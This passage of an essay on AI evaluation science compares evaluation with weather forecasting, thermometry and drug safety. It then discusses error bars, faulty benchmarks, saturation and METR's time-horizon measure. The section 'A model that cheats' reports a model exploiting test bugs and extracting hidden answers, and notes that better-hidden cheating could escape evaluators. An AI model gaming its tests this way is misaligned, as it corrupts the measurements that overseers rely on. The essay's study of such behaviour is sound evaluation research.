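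Since then, forecasts three to ten days ahead have gained about one day of range per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. A comparison quoted in Big Think shows the same rate over about forty years, with a modern five-day forecast as good as a one-day forecast was in 1980. Forecasters therefore needed some 3,650 daily rounds of checking to gain each extra day. This steady progress is impressive, but it is slow for a field with such good feedback.

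How often weather forecasts were checked did not determine how fast they improved. Simmons and Hollingsworth, in *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction*, found that forecasts for the northern hemisphere had gained about a day of lead time in a decade, while those for the southern hemisphere had gained about as much in three years, though both were checked daily. Bauer and colleagues credit satellites, which observe the whole globe, and better ways of feeding their data into the models. One of these methods, 4D-Var, estimates the current state of the atmosphere by fitting a forecast model to observations spread over a period of time. Daily checking could show that 4D-Var worked, but developing it took more than ten years, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) did not put it into use until 1997.

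Even with daily checks, progress can be hard to see from year to year. ECMWF upgraded its main forecasting system in November 2024, and *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that two important scores improved in 73% of comparisons. The average error of the six-day forecast fell to its lowest level so far, but one long-running measure of skill showed no clear gain for the year. The upgrade also made some of the individual forecasts in each batch too extreme, which ECMWF noticed only after the new system was in service. A field with a single score and no daily checks might have missed the improvement or the fault.

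Checking forecasts also taught forecasters how much confidence to place in a prediction. They run many forecasts from slightly different starting conditions and see how much the results differ. The probabilities are sound if it rains about 70% of the time when forecasters give it a 70% chance. They have learned that they can predict dangerous weather only roughly one to two weeks ahead.

Earthquake forecasts are much harder to check than weather forecasts. If a seismologist gives a fault a 10% chance of a major earthquake in the next thirty years, they will see only one outcome in that time, and neither an earthquake nor its absence would show that 10% was wrong. A daily weather forecaster can check about 11,000 forecasts over the same period. Seismologists can pool data from many faults, but only by assuming that the faults behave alike. Tests of whether a model can write a working exploit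 are like weather forecasts because they give many results, while a forecast that AI will help somebody cause a pandemic is more like an earthquake forecast.

### Harms that appear only in use

Frequent evidence can also mislead people who are measuring the wrong thing. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* recounts that the number of cars on the road grew tenfold in the early twentieth century and fatal crashes multiplied, so there was plenty of data. The industry blamed drivers and responded with driver education, licences and laws against drunk driving. Deaths kept rising, and attention turned to the car's "crashworthiness", or how well it protects people in a collision. In the United States, Ralph Nader and other campaigners won a national vehicle safety law in 1966. By one official estimate, vehicle safety measures saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. European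 regulators later widened crashworthiness to cover pedestrians and cyclists.

Drug regulators have a better system for harms too rare to appear in a trial. If a side effect affects one person in 20,000, a trial of 20,000 people has a 37% chance of including no cases, whereas ten million patients would produce about 500. Doctors and manufacturers therefore have to report suspected side effects after a product goes on sale. An American database of these reports helped to reveal that COVID-19 vaccines could cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and regulators changed the dosage advice for boys aged 12 to 17. This is perhaps the fastest case here. The vaccines came into use at the end of 2020, and researchers had published an analysis by 2022. That speed was possible because the reporting system already existed and a great many people took the vaccine within months.

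A reporting system collects data only after some harm has occurred, which is no use for an engineered pandemic. Nuclear engineers face a similar problem with reactor accidents. They split an accident into smaller failures that are common enough to measure and then combine the probabilities. For example, if a pump and its backup each fail independently once in 100 demands, both should fail together once in 10,000. But if a power cut also disables both once in 1,000 demands, the joint failure is about eleven times as likely. Evaluators who split a threat model into steps face the same problem, because an AI model that can help with one step is more likely to be able to help with the next. If they multiply the steps' probabilities as if they were independent, they could greatly underestimate the probability of the whole attack.

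### Which conditions AI evaluation shares

| Field | When errors come to light | Does the subject stay the same? | Common unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometry | Minutes, once there are two instruments | Yes | None until makers agreed on fixed points |
| Psychological testing | Years, for real-life outcomes | Mostly | None across all tests |
| Weather forecasting | Days | Yes, the physical laws do not change | Degrees, pressure, wind speed |
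| Car safety | Daily deaths, but with unclear causes | Designs change over years | Deaths and injuries |
| AI and hacking | Hours in a test, unknown for real attacks | New models arrive within months | None |
| AI and biological weapons | Months, for harmless laboratory proxies | New models arrive within months | None |

Frequent feedback helped most when people already knew what they wanted to predict. Weather forecasters knew this, and their forecasts improved steadily for decades. The car industry had new data on deaths every day, but it still spent decades concentrating on drivers rather than the design of cars. AI evaluators could also focus on the wrong thing, because they quickly learn whether an exploit works but not whether a threat model is right.

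A new model can behave quite differently from the last, whereas water was the same in 1847 as in 1693. This is less of a handicap than it looks, because evaluators can save a model and test the same copy again ten years later, which nobody can do with a child or a storm. Saved models could also serve as fixed points. If every new cyber test came with scores for the same dozen openly available models, people could compare one test with another, much as thermometer makers could compare thermometers once they all used ice and steam. This wouldn't show that any of the tests predicted real harm, but it would address Halley's complaint and could be done in weeks.

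Open criticism also seems to have helped. *Maturity of Operational Numerical Weather Prediction* attributes part of the improvement in forecasts to "friendly competition and information sharing" between national centres. ECMWF publishes its accuracy statistics online and each year presents them to its member states for comment, according to its *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities can't be as open, because publishing a detailed test of weapons knowledge could help people trying to build weapons, and the test may end up in the next model's training data. Outside experts can still review these tests privately.

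### Borrowing methods and reinventing them

Optimists can reply that AI evaluation is starting from a much better position than any of these fields did. Evaluators can use statistics that Halley didn't have, and the work of Cronbach and Meehl, which came too late for Spearman. Apollo Research suggests adopting practices such as the physicists' "five sigma" rule, which in its usual form accepts a discovery only if chance alone would produce so strong a signal no more than about once in 3.5 million tries. Adopting such a rule is easy, but it guards only against chance and would not have helped De Luc with the air in his water.

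Burden makes a more ambitious case for borrowing from psychology and the study of animal minds. He distinguishes performance, which is how well a system scores on a particular test, from capability, the underlying ability that explains the score. Suppose an AI system solves 80% of a set of mazes. With easier mazes, its score would rise even though the system hadn't changed. The largest maze that the system reliably solves does not depend on the mix of mazes in the test, and an evaluator who finds it can predict how the system will do on other mazes. Burden thinks most AI evaluation measures only performance. He complains that the rich scientific literature on measuring minds has "mostly gone ignored".

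Others in AI evaluation had already made much the same complaint about Apollo Research. The *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024) applauded its call for a science of evals but commented on "culture, history, and reinventing the wheel". The complaint is only partly fair, because Apollo Research had acknowledged years of work on fairness and bias in AI and had urged people to learn from older disciplines. But its examples of research in the new science came almost entirely from machine learning. The problem is also wider than one organisation. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić et al., 2025) describes separate schools of evaluation that often develop in isolation, use conflicting terms and overlook each other's work. Some borrowing from older disciplines is now under way. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports psychometric-style audits of the AI systems and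 people that judge other models' answers.

Burden acknowledges that tests designed for people and animals transfer poorly to AI systems. Since the 1990s, computer programs have outscored most people on Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker completes a pattern of symbols. In people, a high score goes with a general ability to deal with new problems, but those programs could do little except the puzzles. Newborn chicks imprint on an object and follow it around, which experimenters used to show that chicks know a hidden object still exists. An AI system doesn't imprint, so the experiment would have to be redesigned. The statistics also need some care. Psychologists usually rate a question's difficulty by how many people get it wrong. This works for a large and fairly steady population, but there are far fewer leading AI models, and they change constantly.

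Borrowing from psychology should therefore save AI evaluators the decades that psychologists spent working out what validity means and how to check for it. Evaluators will still have to validate each test on AI systems, because evidence that a test works on people is only weak evidence that it works on a model.

Burden also thinks that looking for "dangerous capabilities" is the wrong goal. He argues that writing malware is general programming skill put to a dangerous use, and that evaluators should study general skills and the circumstances that lead to harm. This is plausible as a long-term aim, and it resembles the shift in road safety from focusing on bad drivers to designing crashworthy cars. But a developer deciding next month whether to release a model still needs to know whether it can break into a hardened network, and a direct test is the quickest way to find out.

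### Choosing the cases

These histories are too few, and too easy to choose selectively, to support a forecast. People tend to remember the sciences that succeeded, so a list like this leaves out fields that failed after a century of work. The start and end dates are also a matter of choice, so the same history can support a long or a short estimate for AI. Thermometry took about 250 years if measured from Sanctorius to Regnault, but 83 if measured from Halley's complaint to the Royal Society's committee.

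Thermometry may also be a poor guide to how measurement and theory usually develop. The historian Thomas Kuhn argued in 1961 that scientists usually accept a theory long before they have quantitative ways to test it. If he was right, people who expect good measurements of AI before a theory of how models work are relying on an exception.

Philosophers also disagree about how far the lessons of thermometry extend. Chang and Barwich (2015), in *Sensory Measurements*, argue that all measurements develop through repeated correction of rough standards, including tests of people's sense of smell. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* (2018) objects that people can standardise the meaning of temperature but not that of quality of life. Dangerous capabilities include both kinds of concept. Whether a model can exploit a named flaw on a named machine has one answer, so evaluators in different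 countries should be able to agree on it. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is more like quality of life, because it refers to "many" systems without defining "many".

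## Automated tests: precision, cost and errors

Automated tests run quickly and in parallel, so they can include more tasks and measure a model's score more precisely. If a model succeeds on a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is roughly how far chance alone would typically move the score. A range of 1.96 standard errors either side of the score will contain the true value in about 95% of such tests. For a model that solves half the tasks, that margin is about 14 percentage points with 50 tasks and about 3 points with 1,000.

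If one model scores 50% and another 60% on the 50-task test, the gap is only about one standard error, so it could easily be luck. On the 1,000-task test, the same gap is more than four standard errors. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

This is elementary statistics, but AI researchers were slow to use it. Miller (2024), who worked at Anthropic, complains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that researchers usually print the highest score in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead could be due to chance. Most of his recommendations come from other experimental sciences.

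### More questions, or the same questions again

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but often they are not. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a model that misunderstands one passage may get several questions wrong. A clustered standard error accounts for this correlation between scores in the same group. Miller calculated it for Anthropic models on DROP and found that it was 3.05 times as large as the standard error from the simple formula. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, the 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones.

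An adjustment like this can change the conclusion about which model is better. In an example Miller invented, one model leads another by 2.7 points on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics questions that each appear in ten languages. If all 2,500 versions were independent, the lead would just pass the usual test of statistical significance. After the adjustment, the 95% interval runs from a 6.1-point lead to a 0.7-point deficit.

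Rerunning the same tasks improves a score's precision less than adding new ones. A score varies partly with the tasks the evaluators happened to choose and partly because a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Reruns average out only the variation between attempts. In an example from Miller, the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across questions. Making two attempts at each question instead of one cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and making four cuts it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

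OpenAI tested Astra on 20 browser flaws. Suppose an evaluator wants to use such a test to estimate how often a model could exploit serious browser flaws in general, and the model's chance of success varies from flaw to flaw as in Miller's example. The margin of error would be about 13 percentage points with 50 attempts at each of the 20 flaws, but about 3 points with one attempt at each of 1,000 flaws. Either test could be run quickly by making the attempts in parallel, but the larger one would require someone to find another 980 flaws.

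When two models take the same test, evaluators can compare them more precisely without further testing by comparing their scores question by question. This removes much of the noise due to some questions being harder than others. In one of Miller's examples, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, it reduces the variance of the difference by a third, as much as adding 50% more questions would. Miller also warns against lowering a model's "temperature", the setting that controls randomness in its output, to make it answer the same way every time. That can bias the score or make it depend more heavily on which questions the evaluators chose.

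According to *evalci* (2026), the missing piece by July 2026 was software rather than statistics. The paper presents a free program that does these calculations on ordinary test results, and acknowledges that every method in it is decades old. The optimists about evaluation science have a strong case here, since anyone can adopt the methods in an afternoon.

### What a run of failures can rule out

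The formula fails when a model never succeeds, because it gives a standard error of zero, which implies certainty. A better approach is to find the highest true success rate at which an unbroken run of failures would not be surprising. If the rate is *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, a result called the rule of three. If a model fails all 50 of its runs, the results therefore support a success rate below about 6%, with 95% confidence. By the same rule, supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000 runs without a success.

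Whether 6% is reassuring depends on how often an attacker can try. An attacker with a 5% chance of success on each attempt has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Hackers can often retry with little effort, so evaluators need a much tighter bound for a cyberattack than for an attack where each attempt uses up months of work and rare materials.

Tight bounds are also expensive when each run is long. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which a single run could cost up to $10,000. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own. At $10,000 per run, $1 million pays for 100 runs, which can only show that the success rate is below about 3%, and 30,000 runs would cost $300 million. Running the tests in parallel would still save time, but few evaluators could pay for that many runs.

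The bound also holds only for the conditions the evaluators sampled. They may have run a model 30,000 times with one prompt, one set of tools and one limit on computing, but an attacker can change all three. Before Naptime gave GPT-4 Turbo better tools, more runs on the old set-up would have produced a more precise estimate of a success rate far below what the model could achieve with those tools.

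The choice of tasks raises the same problem. Miller's method treats a test's questions as a random draw from an imaginary, unlimited pool, but nobody draws tasks at random from all possible cyberattacks. When METR (2026) updated its task collection, it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks, and it thought the new ones probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. It considered the new collection better overall and accepted a slight change in what it was estimating. A margin of error does not cover such a change, because it reflects the luck of drawing from a pool and does not measure whether the evaluators chose the right pool.

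### Benchmarks that were wrong

Running a faulty task again repeats the fault. If 16 of 100 programming tasks reject a model's correct solutions, and the model solves 90% of all tasks correctly, its score will settle at about 76%, however many times evaluators run the test.

Faults on this scale are common in well-known benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, a corrected version of SWE-bench that engineers checked by hand, has 500 problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of them, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Because of how OpenAI chose the 138, this percentage does not apply to the other 362 problems. But even if all of those were sound, the roughly 82 faulty problems would make up 16% of the benchmark.

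The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. This would tend to raise their scores, while the faulty tests lowered them, and nobody could tell from a score alone how far the two errors cancelled out.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that about 30% of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder set meant to improve on SWE-bench Verified, were also faulty. A month earlier, the research organisation Epoch AI issued a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them.

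| Benchmark | Released | Audit or correction | Time between them | Problems with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | February 2026 | 18 months | At least 59.4% of 138 that models often failed |
| SWE-bench Pro | September 2025 | July 2026 | 10 months | About 30% of 731 |
| FrontierMath | November 2024 | June 2026 | 19 months | 42% of all problems |

In each case in the table, developers published scores for many months and released several generations of models before anyone established how widespread the faults were. Some of FrontierMath's faults were newer than the table suggests, because Epoch AI added the hardest problems in July 2025. People may also have spotted individual mistakes before the audits.

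One reason for the delay is probably that people expect failures while models fail most of a test, so they don't suspect the test. Once models solve most of the problems, people check the ones that models still fail, which is how OpenAI chose its 138 problems. This delay matters for safety because a test that rejects correct answers makes a model look weaker than it is. People are least likely to notice such errors when an ability is just emerging, which is when evaluators most need to detect that ability.

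These benchmarks mostly measure general programming and mathematical skill. Tests for weapons-related skills may contain fewer mistakes if experts spend longer on each task. But their makers keep them secret, so they have far fewer outside users to find any mistakes. Evaluators therefore can't assume a private test is sound just because nobody has complained about it.

### What it takes to build a task

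Building tests well prevents some of these faults, but it is slow. When METR offered payment for new agent tasks in December 2023, it asked separately for ideas, detailed specifications and well-tested implementations. An idea might be a sentence long. A specification has to define exactly what the agent receives, what it may do and what counts as success. An implementation includes the files, the computer environment and the scoring program, and somebody has to confirm that a correct solution passes.

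In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI progress, praises how METR made its tasks, though he thinks it drew the wrong conclusions from them. Experts proposed, vetted and edited the problems over several laborious rounds, and METR kept most of them unpublished so that they would not end up in training data. One task has a 3,000-word specification and asks the agent to write software that matches payments arriving out of order from different time zones and in different currencies, without counting any of them twice.

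Human experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes to complete that task. Their time is a human baseline, a measure of how people perform on the same task, and evaluators use it to judge how hard the task is. Baselines also help evaluators find faults in the task, because a skilled person who fails can explain what went wrong. At an illustrative $100 an hour, three expert baselines for the payments task would cost about $7,100. For a task that takes a month of full-time work (160 hours), three would cost $48,000, and the baselines alone for a suite of 50 such tasks would cost $2.4 million. Even if evaluators hired all 150 people at once, the results would take a month to arrive.

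Most of METR's original tasks took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR avoided the worst of this expense. But it was left with too few tasks hard enough for the newest models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that this shortage is one reason METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours.

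Evaluators can save money by using fewer people, but they then learn less about how hard the tasks are. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR relied on a very small sample of human testers, drawn largely from its own circle. If those people were unusually quick or slow, every comparison with a model would be skewed. Miller's clustering problem also applies here, with testers in place of passages. A hundred timings from five testers contain much less information about programmers in general than one timing each from a hundred testers.

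Automatic scoring makes a task cheap to run but restricts the kinds of task evaluators can set. In a passage that Witkin quotes, METR acknowledged that requiring automatically scorable solutions tends to make its tasks less open-ended and leave less room for value judgements. None of its tasks involved other autonomous agents, and few penalised mistakes severely or required the model to ration a scarce resource. A real intruder faces defenders who respond, and one careless step can end the attack. Evaluators can add such features, but each one makes the environment harder to build and success harder to define.

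Evaluators also need to keep the model inside the test environment, as AISI's trouble with agents that acted against real people shows. They need to keep intruders out too, since a theft could expose their secret tests. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems methodically, although it believed that they had reached nothing sensitive.

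Published prices for whole suites are scarce. Apollo Research estimates how long a suite takes, but not its price. It recommends paying outside groups to build tests instead of only funding people to run them. Lack of money may no longer be the main obstacle for the best-known evaluators. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, for a wide range of projects. Yet a forum post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, asked why METR had added so few tasks between 2025 and 2026, and whether it was struggling to hire people who could design them. If the main shortage is of skilled designers, the obvious remedy is to have AI systems do some of their work.

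### Whether AI systems can build the tests

In the autumn of 2026, METR asked models to design new evaluations, which its researchers then scored. The exercise appears in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report on abilities that could speed up AI research. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another task that calls for judgement.

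This is the most direct evidence so far on whether AI can design evaluations, and it is discouraging. How discouraging depends on how the judges would have rated people's first drafts, since METR's own tasks went through several rounds of editing before use. The rating "not useful" also covers both designs that needed another day's work and designs that were hopeless. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the move towards more creative tests, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

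AI agents do better at much of the engineering that surrounds a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. These are OpenAI's internal estimates of its own products, and none concerns evaluation design. Still, they suggest that agents could soon write and maintain a good share of the code for a test environment once a person has specified it.

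Anthropic's automated safety researchers, which Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues described in August 2026, had clear scores to improve, so they could quickly tell whether a change had helped. METR's would-be evaluation designers had no such scores, because much of evaluation design consists of what Bowkis and colleagues call fuzzy tasks.

A clear score does not guarantee much progress. In the expensive METR test that The Decoder describes, the models also had a score to improve. Two of them made apparent gains that turned out to be noise, and two others improved the result by about 1% and 1.5%. Repeated measurement exposed the false gains, but it won't reveal the mistake if a model designs a plausible but misleading evaluation. People may discover that mistake as late as they discovered the faults in SWE-bench Verified.

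The contrast between METR's result and Anthropic's set-up is suggestive but not conclusive, because the two projects differed in their tasks and in who judged the work, as well as in whether there was a score. But it fits what developers have seen elsewhere. Training by trial and error has improved models most in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and developers find it harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

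Evaluators could therefore get more help from AI by turning parts of test-building into problems whose solutions can be scored. Checking for faults is a good candidate, because the audits have already identified hundreds of faulty tasks. An evaluator could mix these with sound tasks and measure how many of the faults an AI reviewer finds. If a reviewer caught 90% of faulty tasks and wrongly flagged 10% of sound ones, it would flag about 248 tasks in a set of 731 where 30% are faulty. Human experts would then have to check only the flagged tasks, about a third of the set, and under 5% of the tasks the reviewer passed would be faulty.

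The reviewer might do worse on new kinds of faults than on the ones in its trial, so people would still need to check a random sample of the tasks it passed. They would also have to decide whether the tasks without faults were good proxies for the danger.

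## How quickly tests are outgrown, and the case of METR's time horizon

Even a test with sound tasks and reliable scoring stops being useful once models pass nearly all of it, which evaluators call saturation. As Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains, a very good model and an extremely good one both score 100%, and two very weak models both score 0%. Evaluators can therefore compare models only when their scores are somewhere in the middle.

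Saturation matters more for dangerous-capability tests than for ordinary benchmarks, because evaluators need failures to rule a capability out. Suppose the hardest task in a cyber test takes a skilled hacker two days. If a model keeps failing it despite serious elicitation, the model probably can't carry out a two-week attack either. If the model passes, its limit could be three days or three months, and evaluators have no harder task with which to find out. Anthropic's quick biology tests left the company in this position.

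### How long tests last

Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of its problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated 14 months after its launch.

The tier was informative for less time than that. Assuming the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grew at a steady percentage rate, the best score rose from 20% to 80% in only about six months. This figure is rough because Epoch AI corrected the test problems after the first score, so it isn't strictly comparable with the second.

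Fourteen months is not unusually short. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by people. Stanford's 2026 AI Index warns that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

Models seem to outgrow cyber tests even faster. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026), David Slater, co-founder of a firm that tests systems by attacking them, claims that his AI agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025 his team had dismissed those benchmarks as "useless". Slater sells an alternative, so he has a reason to criticize them. But AISI's surprise at how soon models solved Zero Energy also suggests that models outgrow cyber tests quickly,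 though a version with the router repaired may last longer.

This is awkward for governments, which work more slowly. Constantin notes that American federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for testing frontier models, at a time when the existing cyber tests already looked obsolete.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, based on how long they take a skilled human. Unlike a percentage score, which can't go above 100, it has no built-in maximum. The tasks are mostly software work and don't test for a particular harm, but the results are relevant to one of the main threat models, in which AI systems take over AI research.

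The calculation has three steps, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, where possible by timing people and averaging the successful attempts. It then runs a model on all the tasks and records which ones it completes. Finally, it fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time:

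ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and the chance of success is 50%. This is much like Rasch's formula for psychological tests, with a task's length used as the measure of its difficulty. Because of the logarithm, going from 15 to 30 minutes counts as much as going from 8 to 16 hours.

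Suppose a model attempts 36 tasks, nine of each length:

| Human time | Tasks solved | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 of 9 | 89% | 8 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 6 of 9 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 3 of 9 | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 16 hours | 1 of 9 | 11% | 1 to 8 |

The model's odds of success fall to a quarter each time the tasks get four times as long, so they halve with each doubling in length. The odds are 2 to 1 at one hour and therefore even at two hours, so the model's time horizon is two hours, although none of the tasks takes that long.

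Now suppose a stronger model solves all the shorter tasks and eight of the nine 16-hour ones. Its odds of success at 16 hours are 8 to 1. If each doubling of task length still halves the odds, they become even after three more doublings, at 128 hours. If the model had failed one more 16-hour task, the estimate would have been 56 hours instead of 128. METR would have no 128-hour tasks to check the first estimate against, so it would depend on one or two results and on an assumption about the shape of the curve. Even a measure in hours therefore has a ceiling, set by the longest tasks in the collection.

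The 50% point can also mislead readers about where a model's ability ends. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points imply that its odds of success fell by about a third with each doubling in task length. If that pattern continued, the model would still succeed 5% of the time on tasks of about 740 hours, or more than four months of full-time work. That estimate is not credible, because it lies far beyond any task METR had. But an attacker who can easily retry may need only a 5% chance, and to rule that out, evaluators need much longer tasks than they need to find the 50% point.

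### Revisions in January and March 2026

When METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, the best model's time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ten months later, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated another 53, some of which had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that a model could exploit. The collection grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

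This made the estimates more precise at the top. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% range fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But the added tasks came from a collection METR already had, and they had passed its quality checks since the original paper. METR also did no more of the slowest part of the work, which is timing people on the long tasks. It had measured times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest, whereas before the revision it had measured times for 6 of 14.

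Most of the new estimates fell within the old ranges, but this is a weak check because the ranges were wide and most of the tasks were the same. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and was still within its old range of 68 to 281. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 dropped by 57%. Because estimates fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones, measured progress sped up. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. METR also re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, so fewer points now determined the trend.

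METR had switched to different testing software at the same time, which could have accounted for some of the revisions. To check, it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old software, but METR concluded that the switch explained only a small part of the revisions. It could make this comparison because the models were still available.

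In March 2026 METR corrected its estimates for recent models, lowering them by up to 20%. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours in February and, according to Lee, 12 hours at the start of April. The correction was small compared with METR's range for that model, which was 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

Opus 4.6 also had twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. Lee points out that nobody could tell whether this was a real acceleration or a statistical artefact. The data on how fast AI was improving were least reliable for early 2026.

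In May, Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of roughly 16 hours, the upper end of the range METR could measure, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR had doubled its supply of long tasks less than four months earlier.

### A model that cheats

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the problem was deciding what counted as a success. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, some of the model's intermediate submissions included exploits that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

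The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that gap equals more than 16 months of progress.

The range can be this wide because few tasks determine the upper end of the curve. Suppose a model attempts nine 16-hour tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails two. As in the earlier example, each doubling in task length halves its odds of success. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 3 in 9 and the horizon is 8 hours. If evaluators leave out the runs with cheating, the rate is 3 in 5 and the horizon is 24 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 7 in 9 and the horizon is 56 hours.

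None of these rules is clearly right. Counting a cheating run as a failure can underestimate the model, which might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success mixes skill at the task with skill at finding loopholes. Leaving it out can make the model look better than it is, because the model may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. For a developer worried about underestimating danger, the highest estimate is the cautious choice. Someone deciding whether the model can do a month of AI research unsupervised should give more weight to the lowest, because real research seldom comes with an answer the model can copy.

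Evaluators can close a loophole and run the model again, usually within days. This would give a better answer than any scoring rule, but it works only for cheating they have noticed. If a more capable model hides its cheating better, evaluators will count more of it as honest success. METR also thinks that how often a model cheats can depend on how the prompts are worded.

METR deserves credit for publishing such inconclusive results. It had tested the model under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post.

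### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

By September, METR was relying less on a single number. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks during 10 business days of access. One was a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and another involved rating conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, or whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Five demanding tasks can provide more direct evidence on that question than 228 easier ones, but they can't produce a smooth curve.

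Kinniment and colleagues published the next large update on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America, it added more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimated would take people far longer than the original ones. The reported doubling time was 3.6 months. Models did worse on tasks that required judgement, including designing evaluations.

The difference affects what a horizon of, say, 40 hours would mean. A logistic curve in task length treats length as the only thing that makes a task hard. If a model can write code for a week but can't tell which experiment is worth running, it has one horizon for work that a program can check and a much shorter one for other work, and their average would describe neither. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further, arguing that horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real research, though that dispute is about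 evidence from the use of models.

METR had said in January that it was working on raising the ceiling, and the longer tasks arrived nearly ten months later. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow six- to sevenfold in that period. For about half of 2026, from Mythos Preview in May until the November update, METR could not use its main measure to set a reliable upper limit on the best models' time horizons.

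### Building for a moving target

Suppose evaluators start building a test today, take six months to finish it and want it to last another six. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, it will double 3.3 times over those 12 months, so the test's longest tasks need to be about ten times (2^3.3) as long as the longest that models can handle today. In general, if a test takes *b* months to build and must last *s* months, and the doubling time is *d* months, the multiple is 2^((*b* + *s*)/*d*).

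The answer depends heavily on the doubling time, and METR's own estimates have varied a good deal:

| METR's estimate | Doubling time | Task length needed, as a multiple of today's limit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, for 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 |
| January 2026, since 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9 |
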